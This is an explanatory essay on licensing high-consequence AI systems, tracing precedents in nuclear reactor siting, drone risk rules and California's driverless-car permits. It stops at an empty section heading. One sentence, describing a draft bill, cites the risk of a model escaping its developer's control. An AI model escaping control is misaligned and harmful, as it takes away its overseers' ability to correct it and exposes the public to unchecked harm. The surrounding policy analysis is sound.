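# Licensing High-Consequence AI Systems: Where They May Be Deployed, What Must Be Shown First, and What the Public Will Accept

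## What does it mean to license an AI system for a particular setting?

A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity begins, and that an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw. Governments license nuclear reactors, vaccines, banks and, in much of the United States, hairdressers. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and several AI companies have proposed licensing AI systems too. Some AI systems already need this kind of permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI before they go on sale, and some places require permits for driverless cars.

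The proposals mostly concern high-consequence systems, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could kill or seriously injure people, or cause very large losses, even if this happens rarely. A driverless lorry is one example, and a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, may be another. The threshold for harm is a matter of choice, and proposals set it at different levels. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concerns significant physical harm, or disruption of key societal functions, on a global scale. The AI developer Anthropic set a lower threshold in a draft bill that it shared with members of Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people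 killed or seriously injured, provided the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

A system's deployment setting is the set of conditions in which it may operate: the place, the people exposed, the task, the users and the networks it can reach. A licence for a setting permits the system to operate under those conditions. For example, a program that reads scans might be licensed to flag suspicious images for a radiologist but not to decide on its own to send patients home. Some proposals would license the company instead, as banking law does, but an authority can learn little from a company's good standing about whether one of its products should be allowed to operate on a busy street.

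### Licences and weaker instruments

People often use "licensing" in public debate to refer to several other instruments too. These differ most clearly in whether a firm needs official approval before it starts.

| Instrument | What the firm does | May it start without an official yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes information about the system, such as test results | Yes |
| Registration | Gives information to a government body, which keeps a record | Yes, once it has filed |
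| Audit | Has an auditor check the system against the firm's claims or a standard | Yes, unless another law makes a pass the condition |
| Voluntary review | Offers the system to government testers before release | Yes |
| Licence | Applies, submits evidence and waits | No |

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish licensing, in which an authority reviews and deliberates before giving approval, from registration, which is largely a formality. They concede that the line blurs, and a scheme's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing a product's costs and benefits, so the registration is in effect a licence. China's filing system for algorithms is similar. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative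 Analysis* (2026), a provider must submit a security self-assessment and publicly disclose how its algorithm works to receive a filing number, and failure to meet the requirements can prevent deployment.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) says that audits "produce reports, not licenses", and a system can pass an audit and still be deployed unlawfully. The paper also claims that AI has no equivalent of an aircraft's airworthiness certificate or a medical device approval. That is a fair description of general-purpose models in the United States, but it is too broad for AI as a whole because the FDA reviews AI-enabled medical devices.

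US government review of those models is voluntary. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to covered frontier models (the ones it places under this review because of their cyber capabilities) for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and a Hoover Institution analysis. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover analysis. If firms nevertheless wait for government approval before releasing their models, although no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing.

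A licence also changes who has to act first. In 1937 an American drug maker sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, opens with this case because of the law that followed in 1938, which required firms to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse, however, and under a deadline like that a product can be approved because an overworked office didn't respond in time. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would still have to act first. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the developer could lawfully release it unless the court intervened.

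The main reason to require a licence is that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late when nobody can repair the damage. This is also a reason to keep licences few. Anderljung and colleagues support licensing in principle, but only for the highest-risk activities where other approaches look inadequate, and in 2023 they thought it might be excessive for the models then in use. Critics doubt that licensing would work even for those activities. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to set up, and that it could let a few rich companies dominate the market.

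### Why the setting changes the risk

Suppose that a self-driving loader fails dangerously once in every 10,000 hours of operation, on average. In a million hours it has about 100 such failures. If it works in a fenced yard, where one worker comes within its reach for six minutes of each hour, the average number of people in reach is 0.1. On a street the number might be 20. The calculation is a single multiplication:

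people exposed = dangerous failures per hour × hours of operation × average number of people in reach

For the yard, this gives 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.1, or 10 people exposed. For the street, it gives 2,000, with the same machine and the same faults. To match the yard's figure on the street, the manufacturer would have to make the loader 200 times more reliable, with one dangerous failure in two million hours. Moving the loader back behind the fence would achieve the same reduction immediately. If one in 20 exposed people is injured, there would be one injury in two million hours in the yard and 200 on the street.

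The multiplication assumes that the machine's failure rate stays the same in a new setting, and that failures are no more likely when people are nearby. Both assumptions may be wrong. Children and double-parked vans are among the things a loader built for yards has encountered least. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that a change of country, driving conditions or hospital can cause large drops in performance even in the best models. Dependability therefore means how far people can rely on a system to do its task without dangerous failure in a stated setting and for a stated time. Updates complicate this because a new version of the software can behave differently from the one the authority examined, so somebody has to decide which changes require the licence to be reviewed.

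The example also treats failures as independent, which may be badly wrong for software. If 5,000 copies of the loader work on streets like the one above, they log a million machine-hours in 200 hours, a little over eight days. If they fail independently, one fails about every two hours, and each failure exposes 20 people. But if the copies share a flaw, triggered by a particular date or a bad update, that makes all 5,000 fail together once in 10,000 hours, the long-run average is the same: 2,000 people exposed per million machine-hours. In any 200-hour period, there is then roughly a 98 percent chance that nothing fails, so an inspector who watched the fleet for that long would probably record no failures. There is also a 2 percent chance that 100,000 people face a dangerous machine at the same moment and have to share the same ambulances.

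Distance matters much less once a system has a network connection. An AI program with access to a water company's controls has every customer of that company in reach, even if it runs in a locked, empty room. Distance is also a poor guide to the danger from misuse. Anderljung and colleagues include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon in their list of dangerous capabilities. The weapon's maker would choose where to use it, so there is no average number of people in reach to put into the formula.

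In such cases, a regulator needs to know how much harm the system adds to what people could do without it. Guha and colleagues compared published chatbot advice on causing a pandemic with what a reader could find on Wikipedia, judged the two substantially similar, and suggested that control over laboratories and raw materials might achieve more. Their comparison covers chatbots from 2023 and is weak evidence about later models, but the objection applies to any licence that restricts one route to a harm and leaves the others open.

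### What a regulator can restrict

A licence can attach limits of four kinds.

- **Distance from people.** This lowers the number in reach directly. Rules that keep nuclear reactors away from large towns are the classic case.
- **Physical or technical containment.** People may be close by, but a barrier stands between them and the failure. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would have high-risk systems demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports.
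- **Permitted tasks and conditions.** The system may do some things, at some times, in some circumstances. A driverless-car permit that excludes night driving is an example.
- **Access.** Only certain people may use, hold or handle the dangerous thing. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues describe, requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

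These limits suit some systems much better than others. A taxi shares the road with strangers, so distance and containment do little to make it safer, and its permit has to rest mainly on conditions. Distance does not help with a chatbot either, because millions of people use it over the internet wherever its data centre is. Limits on its tasks are also hard to write, because its developer does not know in advance what people will do with it. Guha and colleagues contrast this with crash tests, which imitate real car collisions. A general-purpose model has no typical accident to imitate. The remaining limits, containment and access, work only if nobody steals the file that holds the model.

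### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

Most proposals would require a licence to deploy an AI system, or put it into use. Similarly, a drug company may study a compound for years but needs approval to sell it. A licence to develop comes earlier and covers building the system, which for an AI model includes training, the long computation that produces its abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why deployment licences alone might fail for frontier models. A model could be stolen before release. Developers test their models on staff and paid testers well before launch, so the line between development and deployment is already vague. A firm may also never release a model, but use it privately to produce inventions to sell. As a precedent for licensing development, they point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions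 even for research. A development licence for AI could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. They worry about the cost to new entrants and suggest that government subsidise smaller firms.

*Certified Safe* sets out a detailed licensing process modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of aircraft designs. A firm planning to train a model above some large threshold of computing power would first apply for a training authorisation, submitting a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would draw up the requirements for legal deployment while the firm planned an experiment to meet each one. The firm would run the experiments after training. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a deployment card stating the conditions in which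 the model may lawfully operate. The requirements are the hardest part to get right. Guha and colleagues think approval standards are exceptionally difficult to define without knowing the use, and before training nobody knows the uses or, with any precision, the capabilities. *Certified Safe* itself counts producing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements among the major unsolved challenges.

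*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes the FAA's type certification, which approves a design, from production certification, which approves the manufacture of duplicates. Aircraft need the second step because a factory can build a good design badly. It has no close counterpart in software, where copies are normally exact. An authority that has approved a program therefore learns little by inspecting its copies and should focus on where each one will run.

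### Acceptance and acceptability

Public acceptance is whether people tolerate or support a technology, as shown by surveys, votes, protests and use. Public acceptability is whether imposing its risks on them is justifiable, regardless of public opinion. A technology can have one without the other. For example, passengers may love a taxi service that endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and neighbours may oppose a plant that adds almost nothing to the risks they already face.

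## How have regulators tied permission to the number of people nearby?

Regulators of both nuclear reactors and drones make permission depend on how many people are nearby. US regulators have kept large reactors away from towns since the 1940s, and European aviation authorities demand much more of a drone over a city than of one over a field. The reactor rules came first, and the disputes over them raised most of the problems that such rules still have.

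### A radius for every reactor

In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power and later also licensed it, set up a committee of scientists to judge how dangerous its reactors were. The early government reactors had no containment building, the sealed steel or concrete shell that now surrounds most power reactors. The committee therefore imagined an accident in which half of the fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escaped and drifted away in a cloud. By 1948 it had worked out a rule of thumb, which it set down in a summary report in 1950:

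exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, usually about three times the electricity it delivers. For a reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat, or 10,000 kilowatts, the square root is 100 and the radius is one mile. For a large power station of 3,000 megawatts, or 3,000,000 kilowatts, the square root is about 1,732 and the radius is 17.3 miles. The committee assumed that even at that distance a person could receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, enough to cause severe radiation sickness and kill some of those exposed.

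The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area inside it grows in proportion to the power, at about 0.3 square miles of empty land per megawatt. A 3,000-megawatt station would need about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City. The committee drew a second zone outside this one, where people could live as long as it held no large or industrially important town. The committee gave no formula for the second zone's outer edge because wind, terrain, water and earthquakes differed too much from place to place.

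### The siting rule of 1962

The formula suited the government, which had desert land to build on, but private utilities wanted to build near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. During the 1950s, the AEC judged the utilities' sites one at a time.

The case of a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, shows how hard those judgements were. In 1958 the applicant estimated that a serious accident could deliver 4,800 rem to the thyroid, the gland in the neck that absorbs iodine, of a person who stayed at the site boundary in the path of the cloud for eight hours. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and an average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, successor to the committee of 1947, thought the figure much too high as a standard. It still recommended approval,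 provided that the containment met its specified leakage rate and the site was enlarged. Months later its members debated whether it was acceptable for 25 people to receive such a dose, but reached no conclusion.

Applicants disliked the uncertainty too. Officials in Jamestown, New York, complained that the AEC had turned down their site under requirements that did not exist when talks began. Clifford Beck, who led the AEC staff's work on reactor hazards, wanted published numbers even if some were arbitrary. He argued that applicants would then know what was required, and that they would pay for research to justify more favorable numbers for their own reactors.

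The Safeguards Committee objected that no experiment could confirm the numbers, that the public would treat them as certain, and that an applicant who met them would stop looking for other dangers at the site. The utilities feared that people would remember any published distance and that it would later block sites closer to cities. The AEC issued Beck's numbers, but only as guides, and expressly invited applicants to argue for alternatives. It also copied whole passages from a redraft by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, that gave more weight to safety equipment and less to distance.

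The rule took effect in the summer of 1962. It requires an applicant to assume a major accident and calculate three distances.

- **The exclusion area** is land on which the reactor's owner controls access. A person standing at its boundary for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine.
- **The low population zone** surrounds it. The same limits apply to a person who stays at its outer boundary while the whole radioactive cloud passes. People may live in this zone, but only in such numbers that the authorities could reasonably expect to evacuate or shelter them.
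- **The population centre distance** runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a town with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and a third times the radius of the low population zone, and more for very large cities.

Only the third distance refers to a particular number of residents. An earlier draft, in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Minutes of the Environmental Subcommittee Meeting* (1960), would have limited the residents in each sector around a reactor to the number who could evacuate in time. Advisers had also suggested capping the sum of the doses to everyone affected. They gave 4 million "man-rem" as an illustration, which would allow 25 rem each for 160,000 people. The AEC promised to study this cap further and used the population centre distance as a stand-in.

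The AEC published a worked method to show applicants how to do the calculations. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) assumes that a major pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the coolant escapes and the fuel melts. It also assumes that all of the radioactive gases, half of the iodine and 1 percent of the solids reach the containment building, where half of that iodine sticks to walls and equipment. The building then leaks 0.1 percent of its contents per day, in weather that disperses the cloud slowly, while the wind blows steadily towards the person at the boundary.

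A building that leaks 0.1 percent of its air a day loses about one part in 12,000 of it in two hours. Only a quarter of the reactor's iodine is in that air, so about one part in 48,000 of the iodine escapes. The table compares the resulting distances with those from the older formula, which assumed no building.

| Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion radius, older formula (miles) | Exclusion radius, 1962 method (miles) | Low population zone radius (miles) | Population centre distance (miles) |
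|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 1,500 | 12.2 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 17.7 |

For a 1,500-megawatt reactor, the land that the owner must keep empty falls from about 470 square miles to 2.4, even though the permitted dose at its edge is far lower. The new low population zone covers roughly the same ground as the old exclusion zone, but people may now live there.

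DiNunno and colleagues took the 25 rem limit from a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. No standards body had endorsed a comparable figure for the thyroid, and a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that 150 rem was the most the evidence could justify. Neither limit came from a finding about how much harm is tolerable, and DiNunno and colleagues warned that neither was an acceptable dose for the public. The stated aim of the method was to give distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", but five of the 15 existing or proposed reactors on which the paper tried it fell short on at least one distance. The Indian Point reactor, 24 miles from New York City, had an exclusion radius of 0.30 miles where the method called for 0.48, and the AEC accepted its unusual double containment as compensation.

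FindLaw's version of the federal regulation still refers to the 1962 paper as a possible "point of departure" for judging a site, but the surrounding rules have changed. Since 1997, new applicants have used a single limit of 25 rem that combines the doses to all organs.

### Containment in place of distance

Containment began to replace distance as a safeguard in the early 1950s, with two reactors near Schenectady and Chicago. General Electric enclosed the first in a large steel shell, and the second was soon enclosed in a gastight concrete building. By 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was telling Congress that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation as private plants multiplied. AEC commissioner Willard Libby wrote to a senator that the agency would accept a reactor even near a densely populated area if a review showed that its building would let no significant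 amount of radioactive material out.

The industry's case for this was partly about money and partly about engineering. A better design can make an accident both less likely and less severe, while distance does neither. A utility that had to buy miles of empty land would have less reason to invest in a stronger building. Japan's nuclear industry also said that it didn't have the land.

The objection to the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor siting rules is that they assume the containment building survives an accident. Planning for the worst conceivable accident might have required sites hundreds of miles from any population, while assuming that every safeguard worked would have allowed a reactor anywhere. The commission's staff instead planned for the "maximum credible accident", the most dangerous release they thought could follow from a single failure or mistake. In that accident, the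 fuel melts and the pipes break, but the containment holds.

DiNunno and colleagues make many assumptions that exaggerate the danger. Shifts in the wind could cut the dose by a factor of 2 to 50, and ordinary weather by 5 to 1,000. But they write that if the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would rise by "many orders of magnitude". By their figures, all of the airborne iodine could then escape, whereas the calculation for the exclusion area assumes that one part in 12,000 does. None of the favourable factors would reliably make up for that. The AEC used the population centre distance to guard against such a failure, and the industry tried harder to remove that distance than any other.

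An early dispute over siting a reactor near a city reached the Supreme Court. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) permitted a consortium to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, some 30 miles from Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted there was yet enough information to be sure the design was safe. Labour unions sued. An appeals court ruled that the AEC needed compelling reasons to license a reactor near a large city, and that it had to settle the safety question before construction started. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings by seven votes to two, holding that the AEC could leave its definitive finding on safety until it licensed the reactor to operate. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought that would be too late: "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". In October 1966, after the reactor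 had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Little radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt.

Douglas's point is a problem for any rule about location. The regulator has to approve the site early, while much of the design is unsettled, and a reactor can't be moved afterwards. The safeguards meant to compensate for a crowded site are therefore only plans when the regulator accepts them.

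By 1966 the AEC's advisers had realised that the melted core of a big reactor could produce enough heat and pressure to break through the containment building, so the building was no longer an independent barrier. The AEC responded by demanding better emergency cooling systems to keep the core from melting. A bitter public argument followed in the early 1970s over whether those systems would work.

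Experience since then supports both sides. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment held and very little iodine escaped. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors, their containments leaked after the fuel melted, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. A containment can protect people far better than a few miles of distance, but a single event such as a flood or power cut can disable several safeguards at once, while the distance to the nearest town stays the same.

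### A reactor for Queens

In December 1962, Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, took the argument for containment to its extreme by applying to build a reactor at Ravenswood in Long Island City, directly across the East River from Manhattan. With an oil-fired heater to heat its steam further, the plant would have produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, more than all the nuclear plants then operating in the United States combined. About five million people were within five miles of the site during the day.

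No site in the middle of a city could provide the distances in the new rule, so the company proposed concrete and steel barriers instead. The reactor would stand inside a concrete structure 150 feet across with walls seven feet thick, and an outer concrete shell would add another five and a half feet. Between the concrete layers, two steel shells would enclose a space kept below atmospheric pressure so that air would leak inwards. The company pointed out that its coal plant on the site already polluted the neighbourhood, and that a reactor outside the city would need costly transmission lines.

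Residents and the Queens borough president opposed the plan at a public meeting in February 1963, and two campaign groups formed to fight it. In Congress, the company's chairman called the concerns "rather silly". David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the AEC, testified that he would not dream of living in Queens if it had a large nuclear plant. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman at the time, replied that he would not fear having his family live near a modern one. In June a city council member introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors in the city.

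The AEC's specialists were less confident than its chairman. They reminded the company that the siting standards assumed an empty circle of one mile around the plant and few people out to about 16 miles. They concluded that they could not count on the proposed containment to prevent a release in either the maximum credible accident or a worse one. Because the site lacked the distance the standards assumed, any error in the leakage estimate could affect millions of people. The staff passed this on informally. In January 1964 the company withdrew the application, saying that it had found cheaper hydroelectric power in Canada, although its comparison left out the cost of the transmission lines.

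Both the neighbours and the regulators had given the company reasons to withdraw, and nobody knows for certain which mattered more. The AEC never refused the application, so the case set no legal limit on how much distance containment could replace. After later plans for reactors on a river island and off the coast also met opposition, the company kept to an informal understanding that it would build no reactor closer to the city than Indian Point.

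### Frequency as well as size

F. R. Farmer, an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, criticized the idea of a maximum credible accident at a conference in Vienna in 1967. Under that concept, designers must protect the public fully against accidents judged credible and may ignore the rest, though no sharp difference in likelihood separates the two groups. In *Siting Criteria: A New Approach*, Farmer proposed considering the whole range of accidents and limiting how often each size of release could occur.

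He drew this as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the size of the release, measured in curies of iodine-131, and the vertical axis shows how often a reactor might produce it. Both axes use logarithmic scales. A line slopes down from frequent small releases to rare large ones, and the designer must bring every foreseeable accident below it. Over most of its length the limit falls with the release raised to the power of 1.5:

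permitted frequency ∝ 1 / (size of release)^1.5

Under Farmer's line, a release ten times as large as another must be about 32 times as rare. A limit based only on the average release per year would require it to be ten times as rare. Farmer chose the steeper slope because he thought the public would object more to one large accident than to many small ones with the same total release. He then combined the line with weather patterns and the number of people around a site to estimate the harm a reactor there might cause. Population became an input to the risk calculation, and a designer could offset a crowded site by showing that large releases were rarer.

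The approach removes the arbitrary division between credible and incredible accidents, but it limits each accident separately without limiting their combined frequency. An analyst who splits one accident into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, can bring them all below the line without making the reactor any safer. Later methods therefore also limit the total frequency of all releases above a given size. A harder problem is that no one has seen the events at the right-hand end of the line, so their frequencies come from models of how equipment and operators fail. If the analysts overlook a way for several systems to fail together, the accident will look much rarer than it is. DiNunno and colleagues had thought that too little was known at the time to put numbers on such probabilities.

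In 2020, half a century after Farmer's graph, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, endorsed a similar method for advanced reactors. These are designs that differ from today's large water-cooled plants. An applicant plots the frequency of each accident sequence against the dose it would cause at the site boundary, then compares the result with a target curve. Separate limits apply to the total risk from all sequences.

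The NRC changed its population criteria as well. Its guidance for large reactors had recommended sites with no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 20 miles. That allows about 630,000 people within 20 miles. Developers of small reactors complained that a plant with a fraction of the radioactive material had to meet the limit over the same distance. In 2022 the commissioners approved an alternative for advanced reactors, and the staff wrote it into the siting guidance in 2024. The alternative keeps the limit of 500 people per square mile, but the distance depends on the design. The applicant calculates how far from the reactor a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident, and the limit applies out to twice that distance.

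If a small reactor could deliver that dose half a mile away, the density limit would apply out to one mile, a circle in which about 1,600 people could live. The old circle had 400 times the area. This is the containment exchange again, except that the applicant has to calculate what the design achieves. An applicant who underestimates the release will therefore also draw too small a circle.

These criteria may not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by late November 2026. *Just Nuclear*, by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, traces the current procedures through TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, which in 2026 became the first commercial reactor project in nearly ten years to get a construction permit from the NRC. The paper finds many opportunities for public participation, but nothing that specifically addresses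 the risk that reactors will be built disproportionately in communities that are already disadvantaged. A rule based on population density can add to that risk, because it directs a hazard to places where few people live, regardless of who they are or whether they will use the electricity.

### Drones over farmland and over a city

A falling drone usually endangers only the people directly beneath it, which makes the risk much easier to calculate. European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to require certification like that of a passenger aircraft. An international group of aviation authorities wrote SORA, and version 2.5 dates from 2024. For the lightest and simplest flights, European law sets fixed distances. Many small drones, for instance, must stay at least 150 metres from residential,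 commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

SORA starts by giving a drone flight a ground risk class, which the operator looks up in a table using the drone's size, its maximum speed and the density of the population below. Size and speed matter because a larger or faster drone would strike a larger area of ground. Each tenfold rise in population density adds roughly one to the class. The operator must use the density of the most densely populated part of the area, including a buffer around the planned route in case the drone drifts.

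The next step combines the ground risk with the risk of hitting another aircraft to give an assurance level from I to VI. Each higher level lowers the acceptable rate of losing control about tenfold and requires stronger evidence. At level I, an operator can mostly declare that the equipment and training are adequate, while at level VI an independent body has to verify most of this.

A delivery drone with a wingspan of 2.5 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second falls in the table's column for aircraft up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second. The table below assumes the same fairly low risk of mid-air collision in all four places, so that only the people on the ground make a difference.

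| Ground below | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Acceptable loss of control, per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced test range | Nobody uninvolved | 1 | II | 1 in 100 |
| Farmland | 20 | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 |
| Suburb | 3,000 | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dense city | 8,000 | 7 | VI | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The city has 400 times as many people per square kilometre as the farmland, and the drone has to be about 1,000 times as dependable over the city. The two ratios differ because the table groups population densities into broad bands. A place with 6 people per square kilometre is in the same band as one with 49, while a place with 51 is in the next. An aircraft with a wingspan of 5 metres would be rated class 8 over the same city. The method stops at class 7, so the operator would have to seek full certification or fly somewhere else.

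An operator can also lower the class. A well-proven parachute that greatly reduces the harm from an impact lowers it by two. Showing that most people below are indoors, under roofs that the drone would not penetrate, lowers it by at least one more. With both measures, the delivery drone drops from class 7 to class 4 over the city, and needs only the assurance level required over farmland with neither. This is the reactor designers' exchange on a small scale, and it raises the same doubt. SORA requires stronger evidence for the full credit because an electrical fault that stops the motors must not also stop the parachute from opening.

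The method also requires containment. The operator of a drone approved for farmland must show that it is sufficiently unlikely to fly off towards the nearest town. The larger the neighbouring population, the stronger the safeguards must be, up to an independent system that ends the flight if the drone crosses its boundary.

### The American rules for drones

In the United States, by contrast, the FAA has since 2021 allowed routine small-drone flights over people in four categories, based mainly on how badly the drone could hurt a person it hit. The first covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds with no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. In the second, the drone must cause no more injury on impact than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about what a one-kilogram weight delivers after falling a metre and a half. The third raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds but bans flights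 over open-air gatherings. Elsewhere, a drone in this category may pass over people but not linger, unless they are on a closed site and know about the flight. The fourth requires an airworthiness certificate.

The FAA's second and third categories limit the harm from a single crash, regardless of how often the drone fails, whereas SORA limits a combination of how often the drone crashes and how many people are below. The delivery drone in the example might weigh 20 kilograms. Landing under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it would hit with about 184 foot-pounds of energy, more than seven times the limit for the third category. It would probably need a certificate or a waiver to fly over people, however rarely it failed. The FAA's approach is easier to check, because a laboratory can measure an impact in an afternoon, but it doesn't take a drone's reliability into account until the fourth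 category.

Ordinary FAA rules also require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which prevents most deliveries unless the operator obtains a waiver or an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds and regulate flights directly by population density, using five categories. Operators with the simpler permits could fly only over less crowded areas, and only operators who hold a certificate and accept closer supervision could fly over the densest. Flights over open-air gatherings would remain prohibited. Until a final rule takes effect, operators still need individual permissions.

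Part 108 and SORA both apply to automated aircraft, whether engineers wrote the flight software or trained it on data. Under Part 108, a person would supervise the flight without steering, so the software would do much of what a pilot does now. Makers of trained software may find it harder to produce the evidence for SORA's higher assurance levels, but the required level depends on the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft.

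### The conditions that make such rules work

Reactors and drones suit this kind of rule because three conditions hold for them, at least approximately.

Tying permission to the number of people nearby works only if the hazard is local. A falling drone threatens an area that an engineer can map. A reactor threatens a larger area, whose shape depends partly on the wind, but the radiation dose generally falls with distance, so moving the plant protects the people near the original site. Distance offers no such protection against software that does harm over a network.

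Someone must also be able to calculate a worst case. For the drone, this is close to ordinary mechanics, because its weight and speed limit the harm it can do. For reactors, the AEC calculated the worst accident it considered credible rather than the true worst case, and it assumed that the containment would survive. An authority using such a rule must know enough about how the technology fails to justify leaving some accidents out. In the 1950s, the AEC had so little operating experience that its officials told Congress they could not yet write comprehensive standards.

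Finally, the authority must be able to count the people at risk and keep the count current. Census figures record where people sleep, but the five million people near Ravenswood were there in the daytime. A football match can fill an empty field for an afternoon, so both the existing American rules and the FAA's proposal treat open-air gatherings separately. A drone operator can check the map before each flight and choose another route, but a reactor stays in one place for decades while the town around it grows. Regulators knew about this problem when they wrote the 1962 rule, but left it out because they had no solution.

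## How do permits for driverless cars fix where and how they may run?

A permit for a driverless car cannot keep the car away from people, so it limits the roads, hours, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself. In the United States, individual states issue these permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. The rules lifted the state's ban on driverless lorries and tightened the requirements for all other operators.

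### Three permits in order

A company must get its permits one at a time. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must first test its vehicles on closed ground that imitates the intended roads as closely as practicable, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can then apply for the first permit, which allows testing on public roads with a trained driver in the seat who watches the traffic and can take over at once. The second permit allows testing with the driver's seat empty. The third, under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, allows deployment, meaning any use outside a test programme. The second and third permits each require a minimum mileage.

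| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Driverless miles before deployment | Minimum driven in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed of 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | All 20,000 |
| Light (up to 10,000 pounds) | 50,000 | 50,000 | All 100,000 |
| Heavy goods (over 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 of 1,000,000 |

A car that still needs a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over, skips the driverless stage and can go from the first permit to deployment.

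Only heavy vehicles get credit for miles driven in other states, so a company's years of robotaxi driving in Phoenix do not count in Los Angeles. Heavy vehicles can get credit for up to 400,000 such miles at each stage. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the out-of-state setting must be similar to the Californian one in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings, but need not be identical.

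The 50,000 miles that light vehicles must drive at each stage is a short distance by the industry's standards. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a stage in 50 days. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), so 50,000 miles is about two days of their combined testing.

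To get the next permit, a company must not only reach the mileage but also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and satisfy the DMV that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington points out that the rules never define that phrase, which leaves the DMV wide discretion. A robotaxi company also needs separate permission from the state's utilities commission, because the DMV's permits cover the driving and not the taxi business. During testing, the company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

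### The operational design domain

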